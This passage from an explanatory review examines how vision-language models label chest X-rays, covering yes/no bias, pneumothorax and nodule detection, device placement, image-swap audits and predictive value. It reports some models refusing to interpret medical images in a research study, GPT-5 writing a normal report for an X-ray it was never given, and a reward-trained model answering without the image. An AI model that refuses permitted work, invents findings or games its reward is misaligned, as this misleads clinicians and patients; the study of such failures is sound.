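LLaVA-NeXT and Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest error rates on the yes-or-no questions, but only because they nearly always answered "yes". That was the right answer to 79% of the questions, so always answering "yes" would give an error rate of 21%. Balanced accuracy reveals this bias. GPT-5.1 made more errors but was much better at distinguishing X-rays with a finding from those without it. Qwen2-VL mostly answered "no", with a sensitivity of 20.8% and a specificity of 88.8%.

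The same tendencies explain much of the first table. The correct answer to the yes-or-no question is always "no" for a normal X-ray, so a model that always answers "yes" gets that question wrong every time. This contributes to Gemini 3 Flash's 89.1% error rate on normal X-rays. On X-rays with findings, its error rate is close to two thirds. A model would get that rate if it correctly answered "yes" to nearly every yes-or-no question and made at least one mistake in each of the two longer answers.

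A model's bias towards "yes" or "no" may not carry over to its successors. Qwen2-VL tended to answer "no", but Qwen3.8-27B, a much newer model in the same family, tended to answer "yes". *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B answered "yes" to 88% of questions about findings on CT scans, where the average prevalence was 17%, and that its accuracy was 27.7%. It showed the same pattern on X-rays with tubes and catheters.

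### How far to trust HalluCXR's figures

The headline range is the share of answers with at least one error, not the share of labels that were wrong. An answer with 12 findings therefore counts as an error even if only one is wrong. Longer answers contained more errors. Combining the six models removed many invented findings but caused more real findings to be missed.

Asking for a differential diagnosis encourages speculation. A radiologist who lists possible causes for a shadow does not claim that the patient has all of them, but HalluCXR's program can count each one as invented. On a normal X-ray there is nothing to explain, so almost any answer except "normal" is an error. The five models that write text made errors in 96.5% to 98.8% of their differential diagnosis answers. These answers make up a third of the total, so they raise every model's overall error rate.

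Wang and Li treated the automatic labels as correct and counted any finding that the report did not mention as absent. But Jain and colleagues found that reports often omit an enlarged heart or an opacity. Those are two of the three findings that the models in HalluCXR were most often counted as inventing, so some of these findings were probably on the X-ray. This explanation is weaker for pleural effusion, which the reports in Jain and colleagues' data seldom omitted. HalluCXR also classed X-rays as "normal" if they had no positive label, so some of those may not have been normal.

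Wang and Li also had a Gemini model rate how serious the errors were. From its ratings, they report that between 36.4% and 80.2% of answers contained a clinically dangerous error, though GPT-5.1's figure came from the keyword program. The Gemini model was too strict. People checked 210 of the same answers and found no errors in 38, but Gemini marked 34 of those 38 as containing an error. Its severity ratings were within one point of people's in 97.1% of cases, but this is weak evidence because the scale runs from one to three, so rating every error "two" would score 100%.

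### Pneumothorax

A pneumothorax is a good test of image labelling because it can be urgent and often shows only as a thin line near the edge of the lung. Radiologists have also outlined thousands of them in the public SIIM-ACR dataset, so researchers do not have to rely on labels from reports.

*Large-scale evaluation of multimodal large language models for pneumothorax detection* (2026) describes a test of GPT-4o, Gemini 2 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on 10,675 of these X-rays, 22.3% of them with a pneumothorax. Researchers in Izmir ran the models in October and November 2025, telling them to answer 1 if a pneumothorax was present or strongly suspected and 0 if not. All three models had a specificity above 90%, but sensitivity was only 16% to 36%, depending on the model and the size of the pneumothorax. Even among the 238 largest pneumothoraces, the best model found only about a third.

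Gemini 2 Pro had the highest accuracy, 79%, but a program that always answered "no pneumothorax" would have been 78% accurate. The researchers suggest that such models could help to confirm a pneumothorax, though not to rule one out. The published figures give little support even for using them to confirm one, because Gemini 2 Pro's accuracy and its specificity of 95% imply that only half to two thirds of its positive answers were right. That share would be lower in a hospital where pneumothorax is rarer.

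Some models miss every case. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, asked five open models 6,048 yes-or-no questions about X-rays from the NIH's ChestX-ray14 dataset. The questions covered seven findings, each with 432 X-rays labelled positive and 432 labelled negative. MedVLM-R1 answered "no" to 98.6% of the questions. The table shows the sensitivity of the other four models.

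| Finding | MedGemma 4B | Lingshu 7B | HuatuoGPT-Vision 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 94.7% | 63.2% | 48.4% | 1.9% |
| Cardiomegaly | 73.8% | 51.2% | 12.3% | 29.2% |
| Effusion | 78.7% | 70.1% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Infiltration | 60.4% | 58.6% | 64.1% | 40.0% |
| Mass | 46.1% | 61.6% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Nodule | 43.3% | 53.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Pneumothorax | 37.7% | 67.1% | 0% | 0% |

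"Infiltration" is an older term for a hazy or dense area in the lung. MedGemma's 94.7% for atelectasis overstates how well it recognises the finding, because it also reported atelectasis on 68% of the X-rays labelled negative. It had the highest accuracy across all findings, 69.8%, but missed most of the pneumothoraces.

HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL found none of the 432 pneumothoraces, and their explanations sounded competent. Qwen2.5-VL would describe the gap between lung and chest wall that a pneumothorax produces and then state that it was absent. Kale and Bajwa tested several possible explanations:

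- **The wording of the question.** Qwen2.5-VL found no cases with any of four prompts. HuatuoGPT-Vision found 6% when it had to answer in one word. The same prompt raised its sensitivity for nodules to 79%, but its false positives rose by about as much.
- **Image size.** Neither model found any of 100 cases at the full 1,024 pixels.
- **Wrong labels.** Both models also found none of 432 pneumothoraces from SIIM-ACR, including the 144 largest. On the same X-rays Lingshu found 86% and MedGemma 47%.
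- **Model size.** A version of Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion parameters found 19 of the 432 NIH cases. MedGemma gained more from size, rising from 38% with 4 billion parameters to 57% with 27 billion.

Lingshu and HuatuoGPT-Vision are both medical versions of Qwen2.5-VL, but the extra medical training fixed the failure in only one of them. Kale and Bajwa trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of the two failing models, and it could detect pneumothoraces, so some of the information reaches the network without changing the answer. On X-rays with a pneumothorax, Qwen2.5-VL gave "yes" an average probability of under 3%, so it was generally far from answering correctly.

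Too few positive training examples can cause a failure like this. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, trained a small model called MedScope-4B, whose first training stage included only four images of a pneumothorax. In a later test, it answered "absent" on all 100 X-rays with a pneumothorax. After they added X-rays from 150 patients with the condition and 150 without it to every training stage, the new version found 53 of the 100 and gave false positives on five of another 100. It is only a guess that the same shortage explains Qwen2.5-VL's zeros.

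### GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Claude Opus 5.5

Gurram and colleagues also tested much newer commercial models. One test set had 600 chest X-rays, half with a pneumothorax. The models could zoom in and adjust the contrast before answering, and they could refer a case instead of deciding.

| Model | Pneumothoraces found | X-rays without one that the model called "absent" or referred |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.0% | 84.0% |
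| GPT-6 Astra | 41.0% | 96.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37.0% | 83.7% |

These results are better than those the Izmir researchers got from 2024 and 2025 models, though the X-rays differ and some of the reference labels here came from reports. GPT-6 Astra still has the older models' pattern of high specificity and low sensitivity. Claude Opus 5.5 missed more cases and gave far more false positives. Gemini 4 Argon found the most cases but reported a pneumothorax on about one in six X-rays that had none. Gurram and colleagues ran each model once, on images of at most 768 pixels on the long side, which may have caused the models to miss some faint lines.

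The study tested Claude Fable 5.1 only on a mixture of medical images that included chest X-rays, colonoscopy pictures, ultrasound and brain scans. It was correct on 85.6% of the images with an abnormality and reported an abnormality on 23.3% of those without one. The equivalent figures for Gemini 4 Argon were 87.4% and 9.0%. Some of the false positives may be correct, since at least seven of the nine commercial models reported a finding on 26 of the 288 supposedly clear images. Because the images were mixed, these results are weak evidence of how well Claude Fable 5.1 labels chest X-rays.

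*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) uses tests with swapped images to argue that a correct answer does not show that the model used the X-ray.

### Lung nodules

Models that write reports do even worse on lung nodules. AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays* covers a study by Mizuho Nishio and colleagues at Kobe University, published in August 2026. The study used 247 X-rays, of which 154 showed a single nodule, confirmed by CT and averaging 17 mm across. The researchers asked five models for a concise report without mentioning nodules in the prompt, and a sixth model needed no prompt. Two radiologists read each report and decided whether it described a nodule.

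| Model | Reported a nodule when there was one | Reported a nodule when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad | 27.3% | 29.0% |
| RadVLM | 11% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 7.8% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| MedGemma 4B | 5.2% | 0% |
| CheXpert Plus | 0.6% | 4.3% |

LLaVA-Rad had the highest sensitivity, but it reported nodules slightly more often on X-rays without one, so its reports carried no useful information about nodules. GPT-4o-mini reported them equally often in both groups. Only RadVLM and MedGemma did better than chance, and they missed about nine nodules out of ten. (CheXpert Plus here is a model that shares its name with a dataset.)

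The prompt probably accounts for part of this. MedGemma 4B found 43% of nodules when Kale and Bajwa asked about them directly, compared with 5% here. The two tests used different X-rays, so the gap is only suggestive, but a model asked to write a short report may leave out a small nodule. Radiologists also miss nodules on X-rays, and the Kobe researchers did not test radiologists on the same images.

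### Tubes and catheters

*Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment* (Güzel, Özenbaş and Saravi, 2026) tested three general-purpose models in March 2026 on 4,813 X-rays from a public Australian and New Zealand dataset. The GPT-4o version was from August 2024, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were current at the time. Each table cell gives sensitivity, then specificity.

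| Device | X-rays with it | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing tube | 1,276 | 53.4%, 82.2% | 91.2%, 88.7% | 58.3%, 91.2% |
| Feeding tube | 1,251 | 39.5%, 81.6% | 44.1%, 82.8% | 56.8%, 85.5% |
| Central venous catheter | 4,707 | 63.1%, 17.0% | 85.0%, 8.5% | 46.9%, 28.3% |
| Swan-Ganz catheter | 120 | 24.2%, 89.5% | 8.3%, 99.2% | 1.7%, 98.9% |

The models may have had low specificity for central venous catheters because they mistook other tubes for catheters. Of the 106 X-rays without a central venous catheter, all but three showed some other device. Güzel and colleagues attribute the low specificity to prevalence, since 98% of the X-rays had such a catheter, but specificity is calculated only from the X-rays without one. On 200 X-rays from PadChest, whose source sample deliberately included patients with no devices, specificity was 64% to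 70%.

Few of these errors would affect a score on the CheXpert label set, which has one label, "Support Devices", for all devices. Gemini labelled 32% of X-rays that had only a feeding tube as having only a breathing tube, but "Support Devices" would be positive either way. Nearly every X-ray here had a device, so a program that always answered "present" would score almost perfectly on that label.

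None of the models could distinguish correctly placed devices from misplaced ones, with balanced accuracy between 41% and 53% for every model and device. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled almost everything normal and missed all 10 misplaced breathing tubes and all 38 misplaced feeding tubes, although it was prompted to choose "abnormal" when unsure. On 377 of the X-rays, two radiologists had a balanced accuracy of 57% to 75% for position and 95% to 97% for the presence of breathing and feeding tubes. The radiologists were co-authors, but they did not see the reference labels or the models' answers. They read the X-rays on ordinary laptop screens.

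Güzel and colleagues also ran the models three times on the same 50 X-rays and measured how well the answers agreed. The abstract gives kappa values from 0.20 to 0.85, but the full results cover a wider range.

| Device | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing tube | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Feeding tube | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| Central venous catheter | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
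| Swan-Ganz catheter | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The zeros come from models that almost never reported a Swan-Ganz catheter. GPT-4o's figures are the most worrying, because a second run on the same X-ray could easily give a different label. Consistent answers can also be wrong, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was consistent about breathing tubes but missed 42% of the tubes.

GPT-4o's sensitivity for tubes on chest X-rays depended heavily on the prompt. On 103 X-rays, its sensitivity for breathing tubes was 32% with a short prompt and 80% with one that told it to reason about each device in turn. For feeding tubes, sensitivity rose from 24% to 85%.

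The scores also leave out X-rays that at least one model did not process. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not process 122 of the original 5,000, mostly because it declined to interpret a medical image. These failures were more common on X-rays with several devices, so the real error rates are probably a little higher.

### Models that write whole reports

*Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* compared reports from five medical models with the radiologists' original reports for 478 emergency patients in Seoul. The models were AIRead v0.2.5, Lingshu 7B and MedGemma 4B, all from 2025, and MAIRA-2 and MedVersa from 2024. Three chest radiologists rated all six reports for each patient without knowing who or what had written them. A report labeller also extracted the findings, and the researchers compared them with the patient's CT scan from the same day.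 The rows for single findings give sensitivity, then specificity.

| | Radiologists | AIRead | Lingshu | MAIRA-2 | MedGemma | MedVersa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of "unacceptable miss", clinically significant | 13.9% | 5.3% | 43.0% | 24.5% | 16.8% | 25.9% |
| Ratings of usable, as written or with minor edits | 74.3% | 84.5% | 41.1% | 65.6% | 71.4% | 63.7% |
| Lung opacity | 61%, 85% | 78%, 71% | 16%, 89% | 51%, 83% | 77%, 48% | 39%, 87% |
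| Pleural effusion | 43%, 97% | 68%, 92% | 21%, 90% | 44%, 91% | 72%, 75% | 48%, 97% |
| Cardiomegaly | 21%, 98% | 87%, 78% | 87%, 62% | 72%, 86% | 73%, 81% | 69%, 87% |
| Pneumothoraces found, out of 9 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

The radiologists' 21% for cardiomegaly mostly reflects what they chose to write in their very short reports. Every model reported enlarged hearts more often than they did, and the CT scans confirmed many of these findings. HalluCXR would have counted such findings as invented.

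MedGemma's reports had a median of 275 words and tended to list possibilities, which raised its sensitivity for lung opacity but cut its specificity to 48%. Lingshu's results also depended heavily on the method. It found 67% of the pneumothoraces when Kale and Bajwa asked about them directly, but none of the nine in Seoul, where it wrote reports. The Seoul researchers also checked for statements that no one could draw from a single frontal X-ray, such as comparisons with an earlier image. These appeared in 5.4% to 17.4% of ratings for the four open models and 0.3% for AIRead.

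AIRead did better than the radiologists on both overall ratings, but there are reasons for caution. Two of the study's senior authors are the technical head and medical director of the company that makes AIRead, and both hold shares in it, although a colleague with no ties to the company controlled the data and analysis. Residents wrote many of the radiologists' reports, and the rest date from a national doctors' strike, when senior staff had extra shifts. The three raters also seldom agreed on which of AIRead's reports had an unacceptable miss (kappa 0.07). Kappa is often low for rare events, but the 5.3% figure still depends heavily on who does the rating.

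### Purpose-built classifiers

A purpose-built classifier is an image network trained on labelled X-rays to score each finding on a fixed list. It does not take questions or write text. The Izmir researchers cite earlier research in which such classifiers reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 for pneumothorax at several outside hospitals. MedGemma 4B had an AUC of 0.795 when Kale and Bajwa ranked the NIH X-rays by the model's score for "yes". The gap is large, although the two results come from different X-rays.

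Xu and colleagues compared eight models on the same data. On the 11 findings that all eight could label, two ordinary classifiers, DenseNet and ResNet, had average AUCs of 0.81 and 0.78. CheXzero and two similar matching models scored 0.70 to 0.75. On X-rays from hospitals in China, which were new to all the models, ResNet averaged 0.91 on four findings and CheXzero 0.77. These results are well short of the expert-level detection that the maker of a rival model credits to CheXzero in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*.

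Xu and colleagues conclude that models trained on images and text together beat the older classifiers. The two best, MAVL and MedKLIP, did so, averaging 0.88 and 0.87 on the 11 findings. But both were also trained on specific findings, and MAVL can label only the 24 on its built-in list, so they have much in common with purpose-built classifiers. AIRead also mixes the two approaches. According to the supplement to the Seoul study, its image encoder, trained on 8 million X-rays with reports, marks suspicious regions and assigns them to 61 categories, and a language model then writes the report from that output.

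These results do not carry over safely to children. Xu and colleagues' models were all trained on adults, and their average AUC for pneumonia fell from 0.81 on adults to 0.57 on children. MAVL's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.81, and CheXzero's fell from 0.79 to 0.53, barely better than chance.

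## Whether the answer depends on the image

An image-labelling score measures how often a model's answers match the reference standard, but not whether the model based those answers on the X-ray. A model that ignores the image would give every patient the same labels, yet it can still score well on some tests.

### Scoring well without the X-ray

A yes-or-no question names the finding, and a model can guess the answer from the name alone. In CheXpert's training set, always answering "yes" for support devices would be right 56% of the time, and always answering "no" for fractures would be right about 96% of the time. Answering "yes" also scores well on a test made up mostly of positive cases, which is how two models in HalluCXR got the lowest error rates on its yes-or-no questions.

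The wording of questions and answer options can also reveal the answer. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat the strongest commercial vision-language models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The result shows that the benchmark contains textual clues, but not that the commercial models use them, since those models did not have that training.

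Training on medical image questions can make a model more likely to guess from the text. In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 400 medical questions. It scored 56.5% with the images and 34.5% without them. A version given extra training on medical image questions, with a reward only for correct answers, scored 58.8% with the images and 54.8% without them.

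### An audit that changes only the image

Mahshad Lotfinia and colleagues kept the question fixed and changed the image. Their audit, *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, covers eight open-weight systems, which anyone can download and run. Five are vision-language models that received both the X-ray and the question. Two are language models that received only the question, and one is an image classifier, built on the RAD-DINO encoder, that received only the X-ray.

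The 2,548 yes-or-no questions come from three sources:

- **452 questions about a finding that a radiologist had marked with a box.** The finding is present every time.
- **1,400 questions about MIMIC-CXR images.** For each of 13 findings, 50 X-rays have the finding and 50 do not, according to labels from the reports. Another 100 X-rays are normal, and the question is whether they show any acute abnormality.
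- **696 questions about a sentence from a report.** The model must decide whether the sentence describes the X-ray. In 576 cases, the sentence contains a deliberate error.

The team then changed the image in three ways. They swapped it for another patient's X-ray with the same or the opposite label for the finding. They covered the marked region, or an area of equal size elsewhere, with a black rectangle. They also removed the image or replaced it with random noise or a photograph of a cat.

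Removing the image is the simplest test but the hardest to interpret. The three vision-language models that otherwise responded to the X-ray answered "no" to every question about a finding when shown noise or the cat, unless they declined to answer. Their accuracy on these images depended only on how many of the correct answers were "no". The swaps avoid this problem because the model still receives a real chest X-ray.

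### Measuring the effect of a swap

The swap measures count only questions about findings that the system answered correctly on the original X-ray.

- **Unrelated-image answer rate (UAR):** the share of these answers that stay the same after the same-label swap. The correct answer has not changed, so a perfect system would score 100%.
- **Opposite-label flip rate (OFR):** the share that change after the opposite-label swap. A perfect system would again score 100%.
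- **Swap specificity premium:** OFR − (100 − UAR). This is how much more often answers change when the label changes than when only the patient does.

OFR alone is not enough to show that a system's answers depend on the image, because a system that answered by coin toss would change half its answers after any swap. Its OFR and UAR would both be 50%, and its premium would be 0.

MedGemma-1.5-4B, a medical model, answered 1,249 of these questions correctly. It changed 298 of those answers (23.9%) after the same-label swap, so its UAR is 76.1%. It changed 668 after the opposite-label swap, so its OFR is 53.5%. The premium is the difference between the two rates of change, 53.5 − 23.9 = 29.6 points.

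The premium can also be understood in terms of the model's balanced accuracy on the replacement X-rays. An answer is correct for the new X-ray if it stays the same after the first swap or changes after the second, so the mean of UAR and OFR is this balanced accuracy, 64.8% here.

### Results

The table gives percentages, except for the premium, which is in points. Balanced accuracy covers the 1,976 questions that cannot be answered without the X-ray.

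| System | Input | Accuracy, all questions | Balanced accuracy | UAR | OFR | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | Both | 68.8 | 63.4 | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Both | 65.0 | 61.0 | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Both | 58.2 | 57.4 | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | Both | 46.6 | 48.9 | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | Both | 47.9 | 50.0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
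| MedGemma-27B-text | Question | 55.3 | 53.0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Question | 40.7 | 43.3 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| RAD-DINO classifier | X-ray | 72.2 | 66.0 | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 |

The classifier's accuracy figures cover only questions about findings. Gemma's premium differs slightly from the formula's result because the model did not answer every question after both swaps.

LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question, whatever the image. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about as often when the label stayed the same as when the label changed. The other three vision-language models and the classifier used the image, but when the label was reversed they kept about half of the answers that had been correct.

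MedGemma-27B-text received no image, yet it outscored two of the vision-language models. It answered "yes" to 92.6% of the questions about findings, so it scored 91.8% on the 452 questions where the finding was always present, 4.5 points above Gemma. On the 1,400 MIMIC-CXR questions it scored 46.4%, while always answering "no" would have scored 53.6%. Its overall score of 55.3% leaves out 251 report sentences that the model declined to judge without an image. Counting those as wrong lowers the score to 49.8%, below the 52.0% for always answering "no".

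The swaps show whether a system uses the image, but the share of answers it keeps doesn't measure how often it ignores the image. The classifier used only the X-ray but still kept 40.5% of its correct answers when the second X-ray had the opposite label. A system can keep an answer because it misreads the second X-ray or because that X-ray's label is wrong. Image size may also have mattered, since the systems received X-rays of only 224 by 224 pixels.

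The choice of replacement image also matters. Zafar and colleagues swapped in similar-looking images with a different recorded answer, and the scores of four small models fell by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks and by 48 to 61 points on general ones. But a replacement image's recorded answer may be for a different question, so the original answer could still be right for the new image. Lotfinia and colleagues matched replacements on the finding named in the question. They also repeated the swaps on 1,380 CheXpert questions, and every system behaved as before.

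### Covering the finding

Blacking out the marked region changed 33.5% of MedGemma-1.5-4B's correct answers, 29.8% of Gemma's and 17.5% of Qwen3-VL's. Blacking out a rectangle in a distant corner changed 3.0% to 9.8% of correct answers, and blacking out one in a comparable position, usually the mirror image on the other side of the chest, changed 9.6% to 15.3%. For Qwen3-VL, the gap between the marked region and the comparable position was only four percentage points.

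These rates are hard to judge without a human comparison. On 100 X-rays, covering the region changed 38.4% of one radiologist's correct answers and 13.3% of another's, and the rates for the three models fell between these. Part of the finding is often still visible after the region is covered. One radiologist judged that only 58 of 120 boxes covered the finding's main location, and another judged that only 47 did.

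The models were less confident, on average, in correct answers that depended on the marked region. Qwen3-VL's average confidence was 82.3% for correct answers that changed when the region was covered and 93.5% for those that did not. Gemma's figures were 97.9% and 99.7%. This is partly expected, since an answer that the model only narrowly preferred is easier to change. Still, a hospital could not use high confidence to identify the answers that depend on the marked region.

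### Comparison with radiologists

Two radiologists from the research team answered the same questions about 200 X-rays, half with the finding and half without. They did not see the labels or the models' answers. They scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the eight systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. The systems that used the image wrongly answered "yes" on 40% to 49% of the X-rays without the finding. The radiologists had sharper images (512 by 512 pixels), which may explain part of the gap.

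On a second set of 80 X-rays, all of which showed the finding, LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% by answering "yes" every time. Three radiologists scored between 58.8% and 81.3%. Comparing models with doctors on positive cases alone can therefore rank a model that ignores the image above the doctors.

### Chest drains and other shortcuts

A model can also use the image but rely on the wrong part of it, which researchers call shortcut learning. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists examples such as pen marks beside skin lesions and the patient's position in COVID-19 X-rays. The best-known example in chest X-rays is the chest drain, a tube commonly used to treat pneumothorax by letting air out of the chest.

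Most of the pneumothorax X-rays in the NIH dataset show a drain, according to *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), so those patients are already being treated. In the NIH test set used in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026), 1,692 of 2,665 pneumothorax X-rays had a drain. A model that recognised only drains would find 63% of these cases and miss the other 973, which are from the patients most likely to need treatment.

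Several tests suggest that models use chest drains as a shortcut for detecting pneumothorax. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier classifier with an AUC of 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models that match images with text, including CheXzero. Five detected pneumothorax better in patients with drains. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, was no better than chance at detecting pneumothorax on MIMIC-CXR, so its accuracy had little room to fall on patients without drains.

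The size of the effect is less certain. When Pedersen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the image features of MedCLIP, one of the same six models, the AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. Software had supplied the drain labels for X-rays without a pneumothorax, and the labels had missed a drain in three of the five images the team inspected by eye.

CheXpert labels cannot reveal this shortcut because they group drains with all other hardware under "Support Devices". *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) had to train a separate drain detector and discard the images it was unsure about. The swap test can also miss the shortcut, because an X-ray without a pneumothorax is less likely to show a drain. A model that recognised only drains would therefore often change its answer when it should.

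### Commercial models

Lotfinia and colleagues did not audit any closed commercial models, although the swap tests need only a model's answers. The evidence on closed models comes from other kinds of test.

Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six benchmarks without telling the models. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. These figures include lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no test, a model that scored 70% with images and 50% by guessing would keep 71% of its accuracy. But on a medical benchmark with five options per question, where random guessing would score about 20%, GPT-5.1 scored 44% without the images and 65.5% with them. Microsoft researchers reported in *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025) that leading models, including GPT-5, often guessed correctly without the images.

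The commercial models also described images they had not been given. When Asadi and colleagues asked GPT-5 to interpret a chest X-ray without attaching one, it wrote a report in the usual format, stating that there was no acute abnormality. If an upload failed in a hospital, the same behaviour could produce a normal report for an X-ray that the model never received.

Newer models can depend heavily on the image when the test requires it. In *HumanVQA* (2026), which uses general images, GPT-6 Luna's accuracy fell from 88.4% to 54.3% when the images were removed. In Gurram and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra reported pneumothorax far more often on X-rays that had it than on those that did not. That difference must come from the images, though visible chest drains could account for some of it.

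### Building a test that needs the image

The basic remedy is to ask each question about X-rays with both answers, in equal numbers, so that a model using only the text scores 50%. Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026), in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, applied this to a program that checks reports against an image classifier's scores. Their earlier test, with errors inserted into reports, could be passed from the report alone. The new one combines two real reports with two sets of scores from other patients:

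| Report | High score for atelectasis | Low score for atelectasis |
|---|---|---|
| "No atelectasis" | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| "Atelectasis is present" | Consistent | Inconsistent |

A program that reads only the report gives the same answer across each row, so it gets one of the two right. A program that reads only the scores gives the same answer down each column, so it also gets one of the two right. A small language model trained for the task classified 98.5% of the pairs correctly, while the same model without that training got about 50% right. The reference answers came from automatic labels and score cut-offs, so these results measure consistency with the scores, not clinical accuracy.

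For existing benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of the questions from three benchmarks. It also deletes questions that a model answered correctly by luck, which leaves those on which guessing failed. On one benchmark, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The remaining questions can help rank the models, as the team intends, but accuracy on them understates how well the models use images. *Mirage Probes* (2026) adds that cleaning the text may not stop models from relying on irrelevant parts of the image.

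A text-only baseline takes fewer resources, but its score can depend on the prompt. GPT-5.1 generally scored lower when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess, so a baseline run that way can underestimate how much the text helps the model answer. Results also need to be split by label. In *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a benchmark of CT and MRI scans, MedGemma-4B without the image almost always chose "no pathology seen", so it was very accurate on normal scans and very poor on abnormal ones.

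If a model beats neither the baseline nor doctors, the test may be flawed. On the brain MRI questions in *NeuroQA* (2026), always giving the most common answer to each type of question scored 49.4%, more than Gemini 3.1 Pro (47.5%) or GPT-5.2 (46.3%). But two clinicians averaged only 48.9% on a sample of the questions.

Free-text reports need a different method because they have no single answer that could change. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes one that locates the part of the image each phrase of a generated report seems to describe, disrupts that part and runs the model again. If the phrase comes back unchanged, it may not depend on that part of the image. The method needs no reference report, but the program that locates the region can choose the wrong place.

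## What false positives and misses mean for patients

Most of the error rates for image labelling come from test sets in which disease is far more common than in normal hospital use. A condition like pneumothorax is much rarer in practice, so the same model gives many more false positives for each case it finds. The results below are for image labelling unless stated otherwise.

### One finding, 1,000 X-rays

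Suppose a model checks X-rays from 1,000 patients for pneumothorax, and 10 of them have one, a prevalence of 1%. The model's sensitivity is 30% and its specificity is 99%.

| | Pneumothorax | No pneumothorax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model assigned it | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Model did not assign it | 7 | 980 | 987 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The PPV is 3/13, or 23%, so about three in four pneumothorax labels are false. Of the 987 X-rays without the label, 99.3% show no pneumothorax, only slightly more than the 99.0% among all the X-rays.

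With prevalence p, sensitivity Se and specificity Sp, the general formula is:

```
                 p·Se
PPV = ------------------------
       p·Se + (1−p)(1−Sp)
```

When a finding is rare, specificity affects the positive predictive value (PPV) more than sensitivity does. Raising the model's sensitivity from 30% to 90% would raise its PPV to 48%. Raising its specificity to 99.9% instead would raise the PPV to 75%, though the model would still miss seven of the 10 patients with the finding.

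The table applies the formula to models tested on pneumothorax. The first three rows use results from *Large-scale evaluation of multimodal large language models for pneumothorax detection*, and the last three use results from Gurram and colleagues.

| Model | Prevalence in the test | PPV in the test | PPV at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22% | 36% | 2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 22% | 46% | 3% |
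| Gemini 2 Pro | 22% | 56% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% | 93% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 79% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 69% | 2% |

GPT-6 Astra's positive answers were nearly always right in the test, but about eight in nine would be wrong if only 1% of patients had the finding. This assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in ordinary patients. Sensitivity could well be lower, because some public X-rays show chest drains, which make the finding easier to identify.

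Results from real clinics fit this arithmetic. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (2026), by Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, describes LungIMPACT, a randomised trial of conventional detection software, not a language model, at five trusts (hospital groups) of England's National Health Service. The trial covered 93,326 X-rays requested in primary care, mostly by family doctors. Experts reviewed the X-rays on which the software and the radiologist's report disagreed about any finding. The software had marked a pneumothorax 458 times on those X-rays, and the experts agreed with 11 of the marks.

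The 447 false alarms amount to one for every 209 X-rays in the trial, which implies a specificity of about 99.5%. The software's PPV for pneumothorax was probably higher than 11 in 458, because the count leaves out X-rays on which the software and the radiologist agreed on every finding.

### How false labels add up

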